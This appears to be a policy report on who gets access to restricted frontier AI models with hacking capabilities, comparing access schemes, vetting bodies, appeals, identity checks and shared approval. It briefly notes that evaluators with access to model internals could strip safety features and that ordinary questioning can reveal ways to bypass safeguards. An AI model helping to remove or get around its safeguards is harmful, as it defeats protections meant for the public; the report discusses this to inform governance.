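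In Japan, Sakana AI said its new system, Fugu, matched the performance of Fable and Mythos. The R Street Institute describes Fugu as a system that coordinates several AI agents and is designed to work around export controls. This resembles the clusters of the 1990s, in which buyers linked permitted computers to match one they could not buy. The performance claim comes from Fugu's seller, and R Street repeats it to argue against access tiers. A system that coordinates other developers' models still depends on those developers, so Fugu may reduce Japan's reliance on one American company without ending its reliance on foreign models.

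Governments made larger plans. The RUSI analysis lists a European Union package to strengthen the bloc's technology and a British consortium, including the defence company BAE Systems, that intends to build a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". According to the analysis, the June shutdown strengthened the case for such projects by showing that allies could lose a model overnight. Other examples on its list are weaker evidence. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, before Anthropic restricted Mythos, so it cannot have been a response.

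Countries without the money to build a frontier model can use a Chinese one. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. The Stimson Center expects more countries to choose Chinese AI if Washington can withhold American models at will. But open models are cheaper and easier to adapt to local languages, which would attract many of these countries anyway.

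American companies are a useful comparison because nobody excluded them for being foreign. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The report found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work.

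The chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop better American open models. Barring the models from federal work would protect some government systems, but a startup with no government customers would still have the same reasons to choose a Chinese model. Better American open models would give that startup an alternative. They would also give foreigners an American product that Washington could not switch off, which may attract the countries most worried about the June order.

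### Did exclusion protect the American lead?

American developers still had the most capable models in December 2026, but it is hard to tell how much of their lead came from excluding other countries. China has also had limited access to the best chips since 2022, which probably matters more to its developers than access to Mythos. Open-weight models had narrowed the gap by July, only three months after Anthropic first restricted Mythos, so the restriction is unlikely to explain much of that narrowing.

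The clearest benefit of refusing China was a delay of several months before it had comparable hacking tools. Refusing probably did little to encourage Chinese developers to build substitutes, because they were already competing with American developers and had government support. The computer controls had a similar effect in their early years. They made some machines harder to get in countries that already wanted their own, and the benefit shrank as alternatives improved.

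The case for excluding allies is much weaker. A vetted British bank with Mythos poses little more danger than a vetted American one, so excluding the British bank prevents little misuse but gives it a reason to pay for a substitute. Mistral and Sakana are based in countries that had unrestricted access to chips under the Diffusion Rule, and both began offering alternatives after Anthropic or the US government limited access to American models. Neither has been shown to take much business from American developers, and a company may call its product a response to export controls to help sell it.

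Substitutes also have benefits. If a second supplier in France or Japan can serve a hospital during an American shutdown, the hospital is safer and the US government has less leverage over it. However, substitutes also increase the risk of misuse, because each new frontier developer sets its own access rules and a criminal needs only one careless developer. American officials can reduce demand for substitutes by giving allies access, but Europe's decision to build Galileo suggests that access alone won't eliminate it. The US government kept the right to reimpose the June restrictions, so a European bank that got its model back would still have reason to want another supplier.

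## Which access rules could limit misuse without entrenching the privileged?

Rules based on nationality exclude many people who pose little danger, but developers' private lists and the government's unpublished criteria can be just as unfair. Researchers, think tanks and lawmakers have proposed several alternatives. It helps to compare them by asking which misuse each rule would stop, whose power it would limit, what burdens it would impose, and how someone could abuse it. The last question matters because a rule that takes power from a developer usually gives it to somebody else.

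### Four published schemes

Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, call their scheme Responsible Advanced Access. They model it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to issue a patch. Before that practice took hold, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, and companies often treated them as attackers. Under the Comcast authors' scheme, powerful hacking models would stay restricted, but the public would know the answers to five questions:

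- Who is eligible, and how do they apply?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order do organisations get access?
- Who coordinates the scheme?
- What are the rules of use, and what happens to people who break them?

Organisations whose failure would harm national security, the economy or public safety would get priority access. An existing body, such as the US standards agency NIST, could coordinate the scheme, so Congress would not need to create a licensing system. The priority makes sense, but it favours large infrastructure companies such as Comcast over small security firms. None of the five questions covers appeals.

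Ee and Kraprayoon are more concerned with what happens after a defender gets access. They suggest that governments could decide which defenders to help first by their reach (a cloud provider that protects thousands of customers) or by the consequences of their failure (a water company whose failure would endanger a city). National laboratories would test AI tools on "digital twins", software copies of real control systems, before utilities relied on the tools. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, and extend the programme to allies. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restricting access delays useful products and makes developers' claims harder to check. Their plan would reduce the advantage of large firms, but officials could direct the help to favoured companies or regions.

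In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, sort AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1, for learning, would be open to everyone, including anonymous users. Tier 2, for research and development, would require more identification for more capable systems. Tier 3, for frontier systems, would be open only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes, and developers could not publish the weights.

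An assessor would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating would determine the tier. A school tutor built on a frontier model might score 1 for its use but 3 for its capability, which would put it in Tier 3. Applied literally, this rule would take Fable 5 away from ordinary users, most of whom never trigger its classifiers. Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands. They expect a broad Tier 2 to reduce this concentration but not remove it.

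The fourth scheme covers outside evaluators, who test whether a developer's safety claims are true. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the dangers of each kind of access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, because an evaluator, or someone using a stolen login, could remove the model's safety features. Ordinary questioning is less risky but can still reveal ways to bypass safeguards. They recommend controls such as logins that expire automatically, regular access checks and rules for reporting dangerous discoveries. Google supported the project. The framework does not cover access by regulators or police.

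| Scheme | Who would get access | Who would decide | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced Access | Organisations important to security, the economy or public safety | Developers, under public rules | What a rejected applicant can do |
| Promoting access | Defenders who need the most help, including hospitals and utilities | Governments, working with developers and security companies | Who settles disputes over priority |
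| MAIAM | Everyone in Tier 1, with more checks in higher tiers | Independent assessment bodies | How ordinary people would use frontier models |
| RUSI's framework | Outside evaluators of closed models | Developers and evaluators, by contract | Access by governments |

Nobody appears to have adopted any of the four in full, though parts exist, such as the American programme that pays for automated patching in hospitals.

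### Investing in resilience instead

The Stimson Center argues that governments should spend less effort on restricting models and more on making computer systems harder to attack. It predicted in June that an open model with Mythos's skills would appear within a year, and Moonshot released one in November. The centre also points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while tightening control over models.

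That budget cut was a choice that access tiers did not force. A developer's vetting team doesn't use money that would otherwise pay for patches, and opening Mythos to everyone would not have helped volunteers fix their code faster. But the backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software supports the centre's view that a delay achieves little without repairs. The centre concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

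In biology, resilience is a weaker substitute for restricting access than it is in cybersecurity. Ee and Kraprayoon expect society to adapt to AI in similar ways across fields, "despite differences in speed and timing", but speed may decide whether adaptation works. A browser company can send a patch to most of its users within days. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and most of the world waited longer. A vaccine against one virus may also do nothing against the next, whereas a patch removes a flaw permanently.

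Biology has other defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but they are patchy. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), buyers can evade these checks by splitting an order or using AI to redesign a sequence, and no binding rules require providers of synthetic DNA or AI models to verify their customers. Access limits should therefore last longer for dangerous biological capabilities than for most hacking skills.

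Access rules can distinguish between users without entrenching the privileged. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions AI models refuse, recommends that models refuse one category of dangerous content to nearly everyone. Verified scientists could get answers in another category if an institution oversaw their work. The paper, published in July, found that nobody had systematically deployed this kind of verification for AI. The institutional requirement would improve supervision, but it would also exclude scientists who work alone.

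### Seven changes to the rules

Most access schemes could adopt the following seven rules, separately or together.

| Rule | Misuse it could stop | Whose power it limits | Main cost | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions that expire | None directly | Officials and developers | Repeated reviews | Renew them automatically |
| Published criteria, reasons and appeals | Little by itself | The gatekeeper | Staff time | Prepare false documents to match |
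| Independent vetting | Use by unsuitable applicants | Developers and the White House | Fees and delay | Put pressure on the vetting body |
| Reserved places | None directly | Large customers | Some large defenders wait longer | Apply through a small subsidiary |
| Vetting separate from sales | Approvals given to win a contract | Sales staff | Some duplicated work | Overrule the vetters informally |
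| Identity checks that reveal less | Theft of stored ID documents | Developers and identity-check companies | Users become harder to trace | Borrow someone else's credential |
| Logs, audits and shared approval | Misuse by insiders and officials | Developers and governments | Delay, and logs that need protecting | Appoint approvers who answer to the same person |

### Restrictions that expire

The June order against Anthropic had no end date. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would set one for future orders. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A 90-day order would require a full written finding, and each renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to give reasons for every order and state what would end it. The developer could demand a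 fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

These requirements matter because an expiry date alone may achieve little. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer could challenge the evidence.

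Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after 23 July, the day the House received it and referred it to two committees. The bill will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

The bill limits orders by the government but doesn't cover access tiers that developers set themselves. A developer could make a similar promise about its own tiers. For example, it could review each restriction every six months and lift it once a downloadable model offers the same capability, unless it publishes a reason to keep it. Favoured customers would then lose their advantage once the safety argument for it no longer applied.

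### Reasons and appeals

OpenAI tells rejected individuals that its support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. One applicant complained in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that the website kept prompting him to try again. A reply had said that verification "does not support retries or appeals". OpenAI now allows another attempt when its website offers one, but still doesn't guarantee approval.

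The company has also mistakenly removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue, which it attributed to a technical fault in its process. It apologised but made them reapply under its current requirements, without promising to restore their access. An appeal system could have restored access for anyone who still qualified.

Explaining every decision in detail would help criminals learn which forgeries fail. A gatekeeper can instead give a general reason, such as "we could not confirm who owns the company", without revealing how it detected the problem. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear any appeal.

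Published criteria also matter when the government chooses its trusted partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that, under the current secrecy, officials could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a decision. Clear, published criteria would make one easier to challenge, but only if someone outside the White House could see who had applied.

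Formal standards take years to write, so RUSI suggests agreeing on minimum disclosures now, including what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do. Anthropic already publishes its criteria, but neither it nor OpenAI offers outside appeals.

### Who should do the vetting?

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and accountability mechanisms. But a government that vets applicants can favour its allies, so some proposals would create a separate body.

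Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering a watchdog based on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Like FINRA, it would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) compares two other options. CAISI, the government's testing body, could review models itself, but it has a budget of only $15 million and belongs to the department that issued the June order. Licensed private auditors would be less exposed to political pressure, but they might approve too many models because AI companies would pay them.

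The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* offers a partial remedy. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe and properly tested model, while AI companies would help fund shared infrastructure. Auditors could still be lenient with clients, but clients could not pay to weaken the standards.

All three of these bodies would mainly judge models and developers, not the people who apply to use them. The US system for dangerous pathogens is a closer precedent. Since 2002, the law has required scientists who handle certain germs and toxins to pass an FBI security check, so a laboratory supplier can't decide alone who qualifies. Approval lasts at most three years, and rejected applicants can appeal in writing. However, the system doesn't limit the government's power, and it works through registered institutions, so it would not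 help someone who doesn't belong to one.

A developer that does its own vetting can at least separate it from sales. An employee who earns a commission has a reason to press for an important customer's approval, and Facebook's emails showed how easily discussions of access can turn to money. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* told customers with sales-managed accounts to contact their sales representative to start an application. The representative may only have passed on the paperwork, and Anthropic's current guide sends applicants to a verification website.

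Since 2015, the SEC has barred credit rating agencies from letting people involved in sales help decide ratings. An AI developer could, at little cost, bar people involved in sales from helping decide who gets access, and have an auditor compare approval rates for large and small accounts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a rule.

### Places for those who are usually left out

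A programme could reserve a fifth of its places for small organisations, public-interest researchers and applicants from countries with few participants in the programme. These applicants would meet the same safety requirements as everyone else but would not have to compete with large companies such as Microsoft on how many people they protect. Admitting more users would still give criminals more accounts to steal.

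Reserved places also need to be usable. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics and non-profit researchers access to AI models or computing power. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether people used their access or what they achieved.

Lavinda, a chemist, also reported that an AI company had awarded their laboratory a workspace with 25 places, but the university required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after requesting approval, the team had received an automated ticket but no decision. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but the company could have counted all 25 places as a success while the team waited. A programme should therefore publish how many places people use, broken down by country and size of organisation.

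Reserved places have been tried more widely than most of these rules. One example is Anthropic's offer of 10,000 places for scientists, but it mostly covers general research tools. There is no known quota for small or foreign organisations in the highest cybersecurity tiers.

### Identity checks that reveal less

Anthropic's *Identity verification* explains that Persona, an outside company, collects and holds applicants' ID photos and selfies. Anthropic can view them when necessary but doesn't copy them, so there are fewer copies to steal. But OpenAI has used Persona too, so a breach at Persona could expose security researchers from both companies' programmes.

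Digital credentials could reduce what applicants hand over. Suppose a tester needs to prove that she is an adult with a recognised security certificate:

1. The organisation that certified her issues a digitally signed statement to an app on her phone.
2. The app produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the statement meets the requirements without revealing her name or birth date.
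3. The AI company checks the proof and learns only that she qualifies.

European Union law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and these will let people share selected facts about themselves. No AI developer appears to use such credentials for its restricted tiers yet.

They have limits. A criminal could borrow or steal a phone, and the police could not identify an anonymous user after an attack. A separate organisation could hold the user's name and release it only under a court order, but someone would have to make sure it did not release names improperly.

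*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper about AI systems that request restricted scientific data, argues that cryptographic tools and permissions are not enough for the most sensitive information. It proposes that the data's owner run the analysis, an arrangement much like output-only access. For hacking capabilities, checks that reveal less about users suit the lower tiers best, while people who can direct the most dangerous models should probably still give their names.

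### Shared control of the top tier

Developers already log what restricted users do, but a log of a developer's own use has little value if only the company's managers can read it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors secure access to non-public information so they can check developers' safety claims. The auditors could also check who inside the company had used a model without safeguards, and why. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) favours several partly independent centres of control that watch one another. It also asks developers to publish a register of decisions for every release, which would reveal how they govern their models but not what the models can do.

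An audit may come too late to stop an official or executive from using a model to seize power. Requiring two institutions to approve each especially dangerous task would add a check before it begins. Suppose each institution mistakenly approves 10% of improper requests and refuses 5% of proper ones. If they judge independently, only 1% of improper requests would pass, but almost 10% of proper ones would be refused. If both institutions answered to the same minister, the safety benefit could disappear.

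Government users need this check as much as private ones. American intelligence agencies usually need approval from a special court to monitor someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. In an emergency, they can begin with the attorney general's permission but must apply to the court within seven days. An AI rule could include a similar exception.

The court also approved four FBI applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. A second approver can do little if the first controls all the evidence, so both would need access to the logs.

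The US government already helps review applicants for Anthropic's top cybersecurity tier, but no public rule gives an outside body a similar say over how the government uses the same models.

### One application under two designs

A hypothetical four-person firm in Nairobi tests computer security for Kenyan banks. One bank has found a flaw in its payment system and wants to know whether a criminal could use the flaw to move money. To find out, the firm needs a model that will write a working exploit.

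Suppose the developer keeps a discretionary list and prefers companies its account managers know and organisations that protect millions of people. The firm sends an enquiry in March and gets a standard refusal six weeks later. It can't tell whether the problem was its size, its country or a blurred document. Meanwhile, the bank hires a larger competitor from London that is on the list.

If a developer refuses access to an unfamiliar but honest firm, it avoids a small risk and loses almost nothing. But the refusal prevents no misuse, and it strengthens a company that already had an advantage. The developer could also admit an equally unfamiliar firm the next day because that firm had signed a large contract.

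Suppose an independent reviewer has 14 days to decide and applies public criteria, the same ones Anthropic uses for small testing firms. These include a year-old business registration and two certified testers.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The firm applies and shows that it meets the security requirements |
| 12 March | The reviewer rejects it because one tester's certificate does not appear in the issuer's directory |
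| 16 March | The issuer corrects the directory, and the firm appeals |
| 26 March | A different reviewer approves access for 180 days |
| April | The firm tests the payment system with the bank's written permission |

The approval covers four named people and applies only to work on systems whose owners have agreed to that work. The reviewer can inspect the logs if the developer reports a problem.

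This design would stop careless impostors, but a foreign intelligence service could still qualify by buying an old company and hiring two certified testers. It would then have access for up to 180 days before another review. Under the discretionary list, it might not have been reviewed again, much like the Glasswing members that Anthropic moved into its top tier.

The independent review could be expensive for a small firm. If the fee were $1,000, and background checks and secure devices cost $8,000, the total would be 3% of a firm's annual revenue of $300,000. A public fund could pay the fee for small applicants. If access stopped during each 14-day renewal review, the firm would also lose about 7% of its working time with the model, so access should continue for anyone who applies to renew on time.

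The reviewer would limit the developer's power but could not overrule the US government. Another order like June's could cut off the Nairobi firm halfway through a test, while an American competitor carried on. Ben Lipczynski of the software support company Origina told SC Media UK that losing a tool through a foreign government's decision is "an operational risk". If the FRONTIER Act became law, such an order would need a new finding after at most 90 days, but the firm might lose the bank as a client before then.
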